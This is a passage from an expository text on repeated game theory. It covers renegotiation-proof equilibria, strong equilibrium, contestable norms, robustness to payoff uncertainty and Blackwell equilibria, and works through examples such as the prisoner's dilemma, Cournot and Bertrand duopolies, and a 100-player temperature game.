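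But if agent 1 can send principal 1 one additional message, principal 2 can get any payoff from 0 to 10 in equilibrium. In these equilibria, agent 1 joins principal 1 and agent 2 joins principal 2. Principal 2 then chooses between two actions. One gives principal 2 a payoff of 10 and agent 2 a payoff of 8, while the more generous one gives them 0 and 12. Let σ be the probability of the generous action, so that principal 2's expected payoff is 10(1 − σ). Principal 1's mechanism makes agent 2 just willing to join principal 2 at that σ. If principal 2 lowers σ, the agents may both join principal 2 or choose at random, and either way principal 2 risks the large loss.

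The two-line proof that no equilibrium gives a player less than the minimax value doesn't apply here. That proof holds the others' behavior in the round fixed while a player chooses a best reply. Here the agents see principal 2's new mechanism before they act, so principal 2 can't count on their behaving as before. The minimax value of 10 also leaves out the mechanisms in which principal 1 uses the extra message. Principal 2 can guarantee itself at most 0 when principal 1 chooses second. Randomizing doesn't close the gap between 10 and this guarantee, although it closes the corresponding gap in matching pennies. Szentes's proposal doesn't close it either, since the same payoffs are possible when principals can leave some of their options open.

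In the second example, by contrast, the only equilibrium payoffs are the principals' minimax values. Each agent always prefers to join the same principal, so the teams are fixed in practice, and each principal's minimax value equals what the principal can guarantee. Many outcomes consistent with the agents' incentives would give the principals more, and these would be equilibria if a folk theorem held. They aren't equilibria here because each agent communicates with just one principal and the agents can't coordinate the threats needed to deter a deviation.

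## Ruling out punishments that the players would renegotiate

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, if the players carry out the threat of permanent defection, both get 0 in every round, while returning to cooperation would give both 2. If they can talk, the player who was cheated might propose that they overlook the defection and start again. Farrell and Maskin argue that a player who expects this conversation has little reason to fear the threat. If the players could agree to cooperate at the start, they should be able to agree again after a defection, because they face the same game.

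Economists call an equilibrium renegotiation-proof if the players would not renegotiate its punishments. The strong test lets a deviator hope for any continuation equilibrium, even one that only the deviator likes. Renegotiation threatens an agreement less, because the players will abandon a punishment only for something they all prefer.

### How much the past may decide

In a repeated game, the past affects future payoffs only because the players choose to respond to it. Farrell and Maskin arrange the equilibrium concepts by how much they let history decide:

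- *Nash equilibrium:* After a deviation, history can make players act against their own interests, for example by fighting a peaceful opponent forever.
- *Subgame-perfect equilibrium:* Each player always acts in their own interest, but history can lead the whole group to a continuation equilibrium that everyone likes less than another.
- *Weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium:* History can select one continuation equilibrium over another only if the players don't all prefer the other.
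- *No influence:* Players ignore the past, so there are no threats and they play a stage-game equilibrium in every round.

Under the third concept, a subgame-perfect equilibrium is weakly renegotiation-proof if none of its continuation equilibria gives every player strictly more than another does. Cooperation backed by permanent defection does not meet this condition, because its continuation equilibria have payoffs of (2, 2) and (0, 0).

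A weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium always exists, because the players can repeat a stage-game equilibrium whatever has happened. All the continuation equilibria are then the same, so none is better than another. In the prisoner's dilemma this construction gives permanent defection, which is inefficient. The definition allows it because it only compares an equilibrium's continuations with each other, not with other equilibria.

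### Punishments that the punisher likes

The players can protect cooperation from renegotiation by making the deviator compensate the other player. If player 1 defects, player 1 has to cooperate in the next round while player 2 defects, and then both go back to cooperating. If player 1 refuses, the punishment starts again, and if player 2 departs from the punishment, player 2 is the next to make amends.

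| Situation | Player 1 complies | Player 1 deviates | Condition for complying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are cooperating | 2, then 2 | 3, then −1 | δ ≥ 1/3 |
| Player 1 is making amends | −1, then 2 | 0, then −1 | δ ≥ 1/3 |

From the third round on, player 1 gets 2 in every case. At the start of the punishment, player 1 expects an average of 3δ − 1 and player 2 expects 3 − δ. Player 2's average is above 2, so player 2 does not want to forgive player 1.

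This works whenever δ is at least 1/3, the same condition as for the threat of permanent defection. Eric van Damme pointed out in 1989 that renegotiation doesn't raise the patience needed for cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. A theorem in Farrell and Maskin's *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium* (1989) generalizes van Damme's observations to other two-player games.

To state the theorem, let $g_j(a)$ be player *j*'s payoff from a pair of actions $a$, and let $c_i(a)$ be the most player *i* could get in that round by replying optimally to the other player's action. Suppose the target payoffs $v_1$ and $v_2$ are feasible and above the minimax values. Sufficiently patient players can reach them in a weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium if, for each player *i*, there is an action pair $a^i$ such that

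$$c_i(a^i)<v_i\qquad\text{and}\qquad g_j(a^i)\ge v_j,$$

where *j* is the other player. The first inequality means that $a^i$ really is a punishment for player *i*, who can't escape it by choosing a different action. The second means that the punisher does at least as well as under the original plan.

After a deviation by *i*, the players choose $a^i$ for a fixed number of rounds and then return to the original plan. The punishment has to be long enough to keep player *i*'s average payoff below $v_i$, so that *i* doesn't gain by deviating, but short enough to keep it above $c_i(a^i)$, so that *i* would rather finish the punishment than restart it.

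The conditions are also necessary, except that the first inequality need not be strict. To see why, take the continuation equilibrium that is worst for player 1 or, if several tie, the one of those that player 2 likes best.

1. It must give player 2 at least $v_2$. Otherwise both players would prefer to return to the original plan.
2. Its first-round actions can't let player 1 gain by cheating. Whatever followed the cheating would be at least as good for player 1 as this worst equilibrium, so $c_1$ can't exceed what the equilibrium pays.
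3. Its first-round actions must also pay player 2 at least $v_2$. If they paid less, player 2 would expect more from the second round on than at the start. The continuation from the second round would then have to be no better for player 1, or both would want to skip straight to it. But that would make it a worst equilibrium for player 1 that player 2 likes better than the one we chose, which is a contradiction.

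The sufficiency half of the proof contained an error. In *A Note on "Renegotiation in Repeated Games"* (2017), Günther gave a counterexample to one step but maintained that the stated conditions are still sufficient. In the published version, *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"* (2019), Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon prove the result under slightly more demanding conditions. The correction affects which payoffs the theorem can guarantee but leaves the ones it rules out unchanged.

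In the prisoner's dilemma, the pair $a^1$ has player 1 cooperate while player 2 defects. Player 1 can get at most 0 when player 2 defects, and player 2 gets 3 from this pair, which is more than the 8/3 possible in any individually rational outcome. The same punishments therefore work for every target, and every payoff pair in which both players get more than 0 is weakly renegotiation-proof. This includes 0.1 each, which the players get if each cooperates with probability 0.05 in every round. (Farrell and Maskin assume that players can observe each other's randomizing afterward.) One round of making amends is enough to support these payoffs if δ is at least 10/11. So the folk theorem holds in full for this game, but the players have to use different threats.

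Ismail's credible equilibrium is a stricter test. If a player's plan differs between two identical subgames, that player must get the same payoff in both. Ismail concludes that only permanent defection passes in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Ismail objects to threats that hurt the punisher, but the test also rules out the scheme in which a defector makes amends, even though the punisher gains from it. The scheme fails because the defector changes plans and gets a lower payoff, as must happen in any punishment that the punished player cooperates with.

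### What renegotiation costs in other games

Farrell and Maskin study a Cournot duopoly, in which two firms choose quantities and the price is 2 minus their total output. By colluding, the firms can earn a total of 1, and the folk theorem allows any division that gives each firm more than 0. To punish firm 1, firm 2 produces a large quantity *x* while firm 1 produces nothing. Firm 2 then earns *x*(2 − *x*), and firm 1 could earn at most (2 − *x*)²/4 if it produced something instead.

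| Firm 2's output | Firm 2 earns | The most firm 1 could get |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 4/3 | 8/9 | 1/9 |
| 1.6 | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the firms want to divide the profit as 0.05 for firm 1 and 0.95 for firm 2. Firm 2 could hold firm 1 below 0.05 by producing 1.6, but it would get only 0.64 while it punished, so it would rather forgive and get 0.95. A punishment can hold firm 1 below its share while giving firm 2 at least its own share only if firm 1's share is more than 1/9. By symmetry, each firm's share of the collusive profit must lie between 1/9 and 8/9.

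If the firms choose prices instead, and customers buy from whichever is cheaper, the limits are tighter. This is Bertrand competition. A firm that charges a definite price and makes a profit can't punish its rival, because the rival can charge slightly less and take almost the whole profit. The punisher therefore has to randomize. To hold firm 1 to at most π, firm 2 chooses its prices so that a price at which firm 1 would earn *y* if it had the market to itself wins the customers with probability only π/*y*. Farrell and Maskin calculate that firm 2 then earns an average of

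$$\pi(1-\ln \pi).$$

The firms can't divide the profit as 0.2 and 0.8, because holding firm 1 to 0.2 would leave firm 2 with only 0.52. Each firm must get more than about 0.318, the value of π at which π(1 − ln π) equals the remaining share, 1 − π.

Farrell and Maskin also study two firms that advertise. "Dirty" advertising turns a rival's high-profile campaign against that rival, and otherwise has the same effect as low advertising.

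| | Firm 2: high | Firm 2: low | Firm 2: dirty |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1: high** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 | −2, 2 |
| **Firm 1: low** | 0, 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Firm 1: dirty** | 2, −2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The firms can punish firm 1 by having it advertise high while firm 2 advertises dirty. Firm 2 then gets 2, and firm 1 can get at most 0 by switching. This punishment supports any feasible payoffs in which both firms get more than 0 and less than 2.

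No weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium gives a firm more than 2. If firm 2 got more than 2, firm 1 would get less than 1, because the total is at most 3. Punishing firm 1 would then require actions that also give firm 2 more than 2, which is possible only if firm 2 chooses high more than half the time. But firm 1 could respond with dirty advertising and get more than 1, so these actions wouldn't punish it.

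The extreme case is a variant of stone-paper-scissors due to Lloyd Shapley. The winner gets 1, the loser gets 0, and both get 0 if they make the same choice. In the only equilibrium of the game played once, each player chooses all three actions with equal probability and gets an average of 1/3. In the repeated game, the players could get 1/2 each by taking turns to win, and patient players can do this in a subgame-perfect equilibrium. But 1/3 each is the only weakly renegotiation-proof payoff:

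1. Whatever mix of actions player 2 uses to punish player 1, let *m* be the probability of the most likely action. Player 1 can win with probability *m* by choosing the action that beats it.
2. Player 2 can't win with probability greater than *m*, because only one action beats any given choice by player 1.
3. A punishment that satisfies player 2 therefore gives player 1 at least as much as player 2. So player 1's equilibrium payoff is at least player 2's, and by the same argument player 2's is at least player 1's.
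4. This holds after every history, so every continuation equilibrium gives the players equal payoffs. If two continuations paid different amounts, both players would prefer the same one. All continuations must therefore pay the same, which leaves no way to punish anyone, and the players have to choose a stage-game equilibrium in every round.

Shapley's game is exceptional because none of its efficient outcomes survives renegotiation. Evans and Maskin (1989) prove in *Efficient Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Games* that, for almost all payoffs in a finite two-player game, patient players have a weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium that is Pareto efficient, meaning that no feasible outcome is better for both players.

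Efficiency can still come at one player's expense. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (Kivinen and Kuzmics, 2025) studies an expert who repeatedly advises a decision-maker with somewhat different interests. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, the expert can always tell the truth while the decision-maker uses the information entirely for their own benefit. The expert stays honest because the decision-maker threatens to ignore all advice forever after a lie. But carrying out this threat would hurt both players, so they would want to renegotiate. Kivinen and Kuzmics prove that in any weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium, the decision-maker's payoff is below the subgame-perfect maximum by at least a fixed amount, however patient the players are. The decision-maker does best by getting honest advice and then choosing a compromise. In the standard model of biased advice, the decision-maker's best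 payoff under subgame perfection doesn't depend on how biased the expert is, but under renegotiation-proofness it falls as the bias grows.

### Games with a last round

In a game with finitely many rounds, the players can work out what they would renegotiate by starting from the last round. In the three-action game played twice, they would agree on EE in the second round whatever had happened in the first, so they can no longer support CC by threatening DD. The best they can do in the first round is then also EE, which gives each player a total of 6 instead of 7. Adding more rounds doesn't help, because the same argument applies to each round.

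If the game has no last round, the players can again cooperate on CC. If player 1 deviates, the punishment is one round in which player 1 plays C and player 2 plays E, giving them 0 and 5, before they return to CC. Player 1 would get 3 by playing E instead, but the punishment would then start over, so player 1 complies if δ is at least 3/4. Player 2 gets more during the punishment than the 4 from CC, and so doesn't want to cancel it. This threat wouldn't work in a last round because C against E is not an equilibrium of the stage game, and player 1 accepts it only for the sake of later cooperation.

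Farrell and Maskin report a general result by Benoît and Krishna. As the number of repetitions of a game grows, the set of payoffs that survive renegotiation converges either to a set of Pareto-efficient payoffs or to a single point. In the three-action game, it converges to the point (3, 3).

### Comparing an agreement with other agreements

Weak renegotiation-proofness lets the players switch only to a continuation of the agreement they already have, though they might also think of a different agreement. Permanent defection in the prisoner's dilemma is weakly renegotiation-proof, even though both players would prefer the equilibrium in which defectors make amends.

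One way to exclude such cases is to require every continuation equilibrium to be Pareto efficient. Farrell and Maskin call this strongly perfect equilibrium, a term from Ariel Rubinstein's *Strong perfect equilibrium in supergames* (1980). In the prisoner's dilemma, patient players can still get every efficient payoff pair that gives both more than 0, because making amends is efficient too. Its payoffs, (−1, 3), lie on the edge of the feasible set. In the Cournot duopoly, the punisher has to produce exactly 1 to keep the total profit at its maximum. This can push the other firm's profit no lower than 1/4, so each firm's share must lie between 1/4 and 3/4.

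The Bertrand and advertising games have no strongly perfect equilibrium. Bertrand punishments need random prices, which waste some of the profit. In the advertising game, an action pair is efficient only if one firm advertises high and the other low. The firm meant to advertise low could get 2 by going dirty, so both firms would need payoffs of at least 2, but their payoffs total only 3.

Farrell and Maskin think this requirement is too strict because it rejects an equilibrium whenever there is a better outcome, even if the players would renegotiate that outcome too. They therefore call a weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium strongly renegotiation-proof if none of its continuations is worse for both players than another weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium. The table below shows the payoffs player 1 can get in efficient equilibria if the players are patient. The endpoints may or may not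 be possible.

| Game | Subgame perfect | Weakly renegotiation-proof | Strongly perfect | Strongly renegotiation-proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0 to 8/3 | 0 to 8/3 | 0 to 8/3 | 0 to 8/3 |
| Cournot | 0 to 1 | 1/9 to 8/9 | 1/4 to 3/4 | 1/4 to 3/4 |
| Bertrand | 0 to 1 | 0.318 to 0.682 | None | None |
| Advertising | 0 to 3 | 1 to 2 | None | 1 to 2 |
| Shapley's game | 1/3 to 2/3 | None | None | None |

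In Shapley's game, the inefficient payoff of 1/3 each is strongly renegotiation-proof because the players have no better renegotiation-proof agreement to switch to. But the Bertrand game has no strongly renegotiation-proof equilibrium when δ is close to 1. Roughly, every equilibrium there has an inefficient continuation. If the equilibrium is strongly renegotiation-proof, no efficient division that gives each firm between 0.318 and 0.682 can be better for both firms than this continuation. One firm must therefore get at least 0.682. The formula for punishments then requires the other firm to get at least 0.318, which would make the continuation efficient, a contradiction.

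The failure comes from letting any weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium count as an objection, even if the players would later abandon that one too. Bernheim and Ray (1989), in *Collective dynamic consistency in repeated games*, developed a concept that lets players answer such objections. As Farrell and Maskin describe it, they start from sets of equilibria that are internally consistent, which is the same as being weakly renegotiation-proof. One set directly dominates another if some equilibrium in the first is better for everyone than some equilibrium in the second, and indirectly dominates it if a chain of such steps connects them. A set is "consistent" if it dominates every set that dominates it. The players can then answer any proposal to leave a consistent set by pointing to further objections that lead from the proposed agreement back to the original set.

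A consistent set always exists, but Farrell and Maskin doubt that the reply would persuade anyone if the proposed alternative is consistent too. The concept can also give odd predictions. For example, in the prisoner's dilemma, for some payoffs and intermediate values of δ, the players can only go through cycles of behavior.

David Pearce took the opposite approach in 1987. He let an agreement include continuations that are worse for everyone than others, and rejected it only if some continuation was worse for everyone than the worst one in another self-sustaining set of equilibria. He reasoned that players may accept a harsh punishment if every workable system of incentives sometimes needs one at least as harsh. Under this concept, the loss of welfare disappears as δ approaches 1.

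Kivinen and Kuzmics note that economists mostly accept weak renegotiation-proofness as a necessary condition but disagree about how to strengthen it. Defining all the credible agreements at once leads to the same kind of circularity as in the strong test. An agreement should count as credible if the players would never abandon it for another credible agreement, and as not credible if at some point they would. *On the Impossibility of Stability-Based Equilibria in Infinite Horizon* (Frug and Gavan, 2026) shows that sorting equilibria in this way may be impossible.

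In their example, an adviser gradually learns about a number between 0 and 1, and always wants a slightly higher decision than the decision-maker does. At date *j*, the adviser learns whether the number is at most *j*/(3*j* + 3) and, if it is, learns its exact value. The cutoffs are 1/6, 2/9, 1/4 and so on, approaching 1/3. In equilibrium the adviser can make only one informative report, "low" or "high", and both players prefer a later report to an earlier one.

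After a report of "high", both players would like a second, more precise report. But an adviser who expects to make a second report will say "high" at first even when they know the number is low. If there is a last date, the players can avoid this problem by waiting until then. Without a last date, there is no consistent way to sort plans into good and bad. Suppose a plan to report at some date is good. Plans to report later are better for both players, so they must all be bad. But a plan is bad only if it leads to a point where the players would switch to a good one, and following these switches forward eventually leads to a good plan with a later report, which is a contradiction.

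Frug and Gavan restore existence by assuming that the players ignore improvements smaller than some ε. A plan then survives renegotiation if the report comes late enough and the decision-maker acts on it immediately.

### Deviations by groups

Farrell and Maskin analyze games with two players and doubt that their concepts are right for larger groups, where some players might renegotiate without the others. Robert Aumann had studied deviations by groups in 1959, using strong equilibrium. A strong equilibrium is a strategy profile from which no coalition, including a single player or all the players, can deviate in a way that benefits all its members.

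Aumann found that the strong equilibrium payoffs of a repeated game without discounting are the payoffs in the β-core of the stage game. *The Core of a Cooperative Game Without Side Payments* (Aumann, 1961) defines a coalition as β-effective for certain payoffs if, whatever the other players do, it has a joint reply that gives each member at least that much. The β-core consists of the feasible payoffs for which no coalition is β-effective for something better for all its members.

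β-effectiveness extends the minimax value to groups. The proof, as Sorin presents it in a handbook chapter on repeated games, is close to that of the folk theorem. If a payoff list is in the β-core, then for every coalition the other players have a joint action that prevents it from making all its members better off, and they can use this action to punish it. If the list isn't in the β-core, some coalition has a profitable reply to whatever the others do in each round, so no punishment can deter it.

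In the prisoner's dilemma, the β-core contains only the efficient payoffs that give each player at least 0. It excludes permanent defection because both players can gain by deviating together.

With more than two players, there may be no strong equilibrium. Suppose three people divide 1 in each round by majority vote, and get nothing if no two of them vote for the same division. Any two can hold the third to 0, so the minimax values are 0 and the folk theorem allows almost every division. But in any division, some two people get at most 2/3 between them, and both could get more by voting to split the whole amount between themselves. The β-core is therefore empty, so this game has no strong equilibrium.

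Rubinstein studied equilibria in which coalitions also have no reason to deviate after any history. When players care only about their long-run average payoffs and coalitions can't coordinate their randomizing, this requirement doesn't remove any payoffs. It does make a difference if players use the overtaking criterion, under which even a small lasting advantage in total payoffs counts.

### Can the players bargain after a breach?

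Every version of renegotiation-proofness assumes that players who would both gain from canceling a punishment will agree to cancel it. Farrell and Maskin defend this assumption on grounds of consistency, since economists already assume successful bargaining when they expect players to choose a good equilibrium at the start. But after a breach, the injured player may not believe the other's promise to keep the next agreement.

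Proposing to renegotiate can also leave a player worse off. *Contestable Norms* (Safronov and Strulovici, 2018) adds a stage to each round of a repeated game in which a player may propose a new equilibrium and the others accept or reject it. If they accept, the players must carry it out. If they reject it, the existing norm can specify what happens next.

For example, suppose Ann and Bob get 0.5 each, and Ann proposes an equilibrium that would give them 1 each. If the norm is that whoever rejects a proposal then gets 2 and whoever made it gets 0, Bob will reject Ann's proposal. Ann therefore won't make it, and for the same reason neither will Bob. Safronov and Strulovici compare this to societies that treat a proposal to abandon a tradition as disrespect or treason.

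If two players can make proposals often, such a norm gives each of them at least roughly what they would get in the other's favorite individually rational outcome. That is 0 in the prisoner's dilemma used here, so letting the players make proposals rules out nothing in that game. If both players have the same favorite outcome, they must get it, because nobody can be rewarded for rejecting it. Adding payments between the players can therefore make inefficient norms easier to sustain, since a norm can fine the proposer and reward the person who rejects the proposal. Making norms easier to change improves efficiency but can threaten stability. Under simple majority rule, for example, some games have no contestable norm.

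Ramey and Watson (1999), in *Conditioning Institutions and Renegotiation*, suggest another reason why players may go through with a punishment that hurts both. Suppose two partners can each choose high or low effort, and society calls their relationship "dysfunctional" once one has chosen high and the other low. Society calls it "fine" again only after both choose low. The partners can base their behavior on these labels, choosing high effort when the relationship is fine and low effort for one round when it is dysfunctional.

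Both partners would like to skip the punishment and choose high effort immediately. But the relationship would still be labeled dysfunctional afterward, whether or not one of them had cheated, so nothing would deter cheating. They have to go through the punishment to return to cooperation. The threat of punishment works only if the partners can't change the label themselves whenever they like.

Farrell and Maskin describe work by Peter DeMarzo and Geir Asheim in which any player can insist at any time on returning to the original agreement. In Asheim's version this can make renegotiation dangerous, because a player might agree to cancel a punishment, cheat the other during the supposed reconciliation, and then invoke the original agreement. The cheater would go unpunished, because both players deviated from that agreement by not carrying out the punishment, and it doesn't punish simultaneous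 deviations.

We can't tell from the payoffs alone whether players would renegotiate a punishment. Whether they would matters a great deal for taking turns in Shapley's game, where every effective punishment hurts both players, but less for cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, where a defector can compensate the other player and the threat of punishment works whether or not they can bargain.

### The temperature game again

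In the temperature game, all 100 players have the same payoff, so if one continuation equilibrium led to a lower average temperature than another, everyone would want to switch to it. In a weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium, the average temperature must therefore be the same after every history, which leaves no way to punish anyone. Each player then chooses what is best in the current round, a setting of 30. Renegotiation-proofness thus rules out every temperature above 30, although the folk theorem allows any up to just under 99.3.

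The players would have reason to renegotiate the one-round punishment at 100 degrees. After someone turns their dial down, all the players, including those who are supposed to punish, would rather go straight back to 99. They would like going to 30 even better, and once they are there nobody has a reason to leave.

Two players are enough to undermine the equilibrium at 99. In the comments on the dialogue *Hell is game theory folk theorems*, one reader imagines that Alice turns her dial down to 30 and Bob joins her. Even if the other 98 players punish them forever, the temperature is (98 × 100 + 2 × 30)/100 = 98.6 degrees, which is better than 99. For this reason, another reader suggests strong equilibrium as the appropriate refinement. In general, *k* players who keep their dials at 30 hold the temperature to at most 100 − 0.7*k* degrees, so the number of players needed depends on the agreed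 setting.

| Agreed setting | Smallest group that gains by choosing 30 forever | Highest temperature they can face |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | 2 | 98.6 |
| 98 | 3 | 97.9 |
| 80 | 29 | 79.7 |
| 50 | 72 | 49.6 |

Less extreme temperatures are harder to escape, as *Milder temperature makes a hell stable* also found. But a coalition of all 100 players can always get 30 degrees, so 30 is the only temperature in the β-core.

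The reasons to doubt that bargaining succeeds are weaker here than in games with conflicting interests. Players can't be rewarded under a norm for rejecting a proposal to choose 30, because no outcome is better for any player. Labels like those of Ramey and Watson give no reason for doubt either, since everyone choosing 30 is an equilibrium under every label. A player also couldn't gain by agreeing to 30 and then cheating. If the players can talk and understand the game, it is hard to see what would keep them at 99 degrees. If they can't talk, each might still expect the other 99 to carry out the punishment, and would then have no reason to turn the dial down first.

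## Robustness to small changes in payoffs, patience and mistakes

The calculations so far assume that players know every payoff and the discount factor exactly, and never choose an action by accident. Neither real players nor the economists who model them are that precise, so one can keep only the equilibria that survive small changes to the game. How much this removes depends on which changes count as small, and under one definition no equilibrium can be safely discarded.

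### Slight doubt about payoffs

Suppose the players in the repeated prisoner's dilemma have a δ of 0.4, which is enough for the threat of permanent defection to sustain cooperation. They could also use the scheme in which a defector makes amends by cooperating for one round while the other player defects. If both defect at once, they defect forever. The table shows a player's total discounted payoff from the current round on.

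| Threat | Own action | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent defection | Cooperate | 3.33 | −1 |
| Permanent defection | Defect | 3 | 0 |
| Making amends | Cooperate | 3.33 | 0.73 |
| Making amends | Defect | 3.13 | 0 |

Under the threat of permanent defection, cooperating earns a player 0.33 more than defecting if the other player cooperates, and 1 less if the other defects. Cooperating is therefore worthwhile only if the player is at least 75% sure that the other will cooperate. In equilibrium the players are 100% sure, but a tiny doubt about payoffs can make them less sure.

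Chassang and Takahashi (2009), in *Robustness to Incomplete Information in Repeated Games*, give an example. In each round, chance draws a number from 1 to *L*, all equally likely. If the number is *L*, player 1 has an overwhelming temptation to defect, and otherwise the payoffs are the usual ones. Player 1 sees the number. Player 2 sees either the number or one less, with equal probability. If *L* is a million, the temptation almost never arises, yet cooperation unravels:

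1. Player 1 defects at *L*.
2. If player 2 sees *L* − 1, the true number is equally likely to be *L* − 1 or *L*. Player 2 is at most 50% sure that player 1 will cooperate, and so defects.
3. At *L* − 1, player 1 knows that player 2 is equally likely to have seen *L* − 1 or *L* − 2. Player 1 is at most 50% sure of player 2's cooperation, and also defects.
4. The same reasoning applies to *L* − 2, and so on down to 1.

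In general, the threat of permanent defection requires a confidence of (1 − δ)/(2δ). When δ is above 1/2, this is less than 50% and the chain stops at step 2. So doubt raises the patience needed for this threat from 1/3 to 1/2. Making amends still works for any δ above 1/3, because a player who cooperates with a defector will be compensated, which makes cooperating better whatever the other player does. More patient players may need a longer punishment, however.

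Chassang and Takahashi consider all small disturbances of this kind, building on a 1997 definition by Atsushi Kajii and Stephen Morris. Each round has a new disturbance, independent of earlier ones. With high probability, every player knows that their own payoffs are close to the original payoffs, but in rare cases they can be very different. An equilibrium is dynamically robust if every repeated game with small enough disturbances has an equilibrium that, after every history, very probably leads to the same actions as the original equilibrium.

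Their main theorem reduces this to a series of one-shot problems. After each history, one adds the continuation payoffs to the stage-game payoffs, as in the table, and checks whether the prescribed actions are robust in the resulting one-shot game. The reduction works because future disturbances affect the present only by shifting the continuation payoffs slightly. Prescribed actions that can withstand a slight shift in all payoffs along with a rare large shift can therefore withstand the disturbances in every round. With two players, two actions each, and strategies that need only a finite memory, the prescribed actions must be strictly risk-dominant. In a symmetric case like the table, each player must still strictly prefer the prescribed action if the other were equally likely to choose either action.

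In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the effect on payoffs is close to all or nothing:

- If some subgame-perfect equilibrium ever has one player cooperate while the other defects, essentially all the subgame-perfect payoffs are robust.
- If mutual cooperation is possible in equilibrium but lone cooperation is not, only permanent defection is robust.

As an example of the second case, suppose a lone cooperator gets −6 instead of −1, and δ is 1/2. Permanent defection still deters cheating when payoffs are certain, because a player who expects cooperation doesn't care what a lone cooperator gets. But nobody would agree to cooperate alone. A player who did would lose 6 now, and no individually rational arrangement gives more than 2.25 per round afterward, which is worth 2.25 in total today. The players therefore can't compensate a victim of defection, and no form of cooperation survives uncertainty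 about payoffs. If δ is above 3/4, compensation and robust cooperation become possible again.

Slight uncertainty about payoffs can also reverse the effect of changing them. Chassang and Takahashi describe two firms in a joint venture that become more dependent on each other, which makes leaving less profitable but being left much more costly. In the prisoner's dilemma here, suppose a lone defector's payoff falls from 3 to 2.5 and a lone cooperator's from −1 to −3. The patience needed for cooperation under permanent punishment then falls from 1/3 to 1/5 if payoffs are certain, but rises from 1/2 to about 0.64 if they are slightly uncertain.

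The folk theorem holds again when players are very patient. If they see each other's actions, they can reach any payoffs in the interior of the feasible set that exceed the pure-strategy minimax values. With noisy public signals, Chassang and Takahashi need a condition they call strong full rank, under which every combination of actions produces a distribution of signals that no mixture of the other combinations can reproduce. The ordinary folk theorem requires less because it only has to deter a player from deviating alone, whereas here the players must also consider what happens if both deviate. In a two-player example where the signals don't meet the stronger condition, player 1's average payoff can exceed player 2's by at most 1/2 in any robust equilibrium, although a difference of 1 is feasible and individually rational.

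### One plan for every high discount factor

The folk theorem allows a different equilibrium for each δ. *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) looks for a single strategy profile that is an equilibrium for every δ above some threshold. Such a profile is useful to players who know that their relationship will probably last a long time but can't say how long. The term "Blackwell equilibrium" refers to a criterion that David Blackwell proposed in 1962 for a single decision-maker.

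Some familiar plans already work over a range of discount factors δ. Permanent defection sustains cooperation for every δ from 1/3 up, and the one-round punishment in the temperature game works for every δ from 0.7 up. The difficulty arises when a punisher has to randomize. Fudenberg and Maskin keep the punisher willing to mix by slightly lowering later payoffs after the more profitable of two actions, but the right reduction depends on δ. A reduction that exactly cancels the gain at δ = 0.99 is worth about twice the gain at δ = 0.995, so the punisher would never choose that action.

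More elaborate adjustments can't solve this. Let $g_0$ be the difference between the two actions' payoffs in the current round, and let $g_k$ be the difference in what the punisher expects *k* rounds later. The punisher is indifferent if

$$g_0+\delta g_1+\delta^2 g_2+\cdots=0.$$

In a Blackwell equilibrium, this must be true for every δ in an interval. A power series can equal zero throughout an interval only if all its coefficients are zero, so $g_0$ must be zero. Players can therefore mix only between actions that give them the same payoff in the current round.

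This limits how severely the players can punish someone. In an example from Cavounidis and colleagues, player 2 can hold player 1's payoff to 1/2, but only by mixing an action with another that always pays player 2 more. Player 2 can hold it to 3/4 using only mixtures that satisfy the new condition, and to 1 without mixing at all. If the players see each other's actions, the folk theorem holds once the minimax value is replaced by the value found using only mixtures that satisfy the condition, provided enough dimensions of payoffs remain. Often the two values are the same. They are the same in the three-action game with C, D and E because the harshest punishment is an equilibrium of the stage game, so both players are already indifferent between the actions they mix.

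Mixing matters more when the players can't see each other's actions clearly. Suppose that in the prisoner's dilemma they see only a public signal, which is good with probability 0.9 if both cooperate, 0.8 if one does and 0.1 if neither does. Defecting gains 1 and makes a bad signal 10 percentage points more likely, so a bad signal must lower each player's future payoffs by 10 to deter it. But bad signals occur 10% of the time even when both cooperate, so each player loses 1 on average. Cooperation therefore yields only 2 − 1 = 1 per round, however patient the players are.

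They could do slightly better by defecting 5% of the time. The signal is much more revealing when both players defect, so occasional defection makes it easier to catch a cheater:

| | Always cooperate | Cooperate 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Stage payoff from cooperating | 2 | 1.85 |
| Increase in bad signals from defecting | 10 points | 13 points |
| Required cost of a bad signal | 10 | 7.69 |
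| Chance of a bad signal when cooperating | 10% | 10.5% |
| Payoff net of punishments | 1 | 1.04 |

Since defecting always gives a higher payoff in the current round, no Blackwell equilibrium allows this mixing, and the extra 0.04 is lost. More generally, Cavounidis and colleagues find that for almost all payoffs and signals, and without a public random draw, the players must choose either pure actions or a stage-game equilibrium after every history. Indifference in the current round is not enough to allow mixing when someone is giving up payoff in that round, because later play must then depend on the signal, and a player's different actions lead to different futures.

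Requiring an equilibrium to hold for a range of discount factors has its largest effect when each player sees a private signal and the signals are independent given the actions. If the players follow pure strategies and player 1 gets a bad signal about player 2, player 1 still knows that player 2 was supposed to cooperate, and learns nothing from the signal about what player 2 has seen or will do next. Player 1 therefore has no reason to respond to it, unless player 1 is indifferent between punishing and not punishing. In the prisoner's dilemma, that indifference can't hold for a range of discount factors, and permanent defection is the only Blackwell equilibrium outcome if every signal is always possible. But Cavounidis and colleagues construct a Blackwell equilibrium with cooperation in a version of Chicken, where the players' responses to private signals can average out to the game's mixed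 equilibrium.

### Mistakes and experiments with cooperation

Selten's definition of a perfect equilibrium requires it to survive at least one pattern of rare mistakes by the players, but not every pattern. In 1986 Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens proposed a stricter test, strategic stability, which applies to sets of equilibria. A set is stable if, for every pattern of sufficiently rare mistakes, the game with those mistakes has an equilibrium close to the set, and no smaller set within it has the same property.

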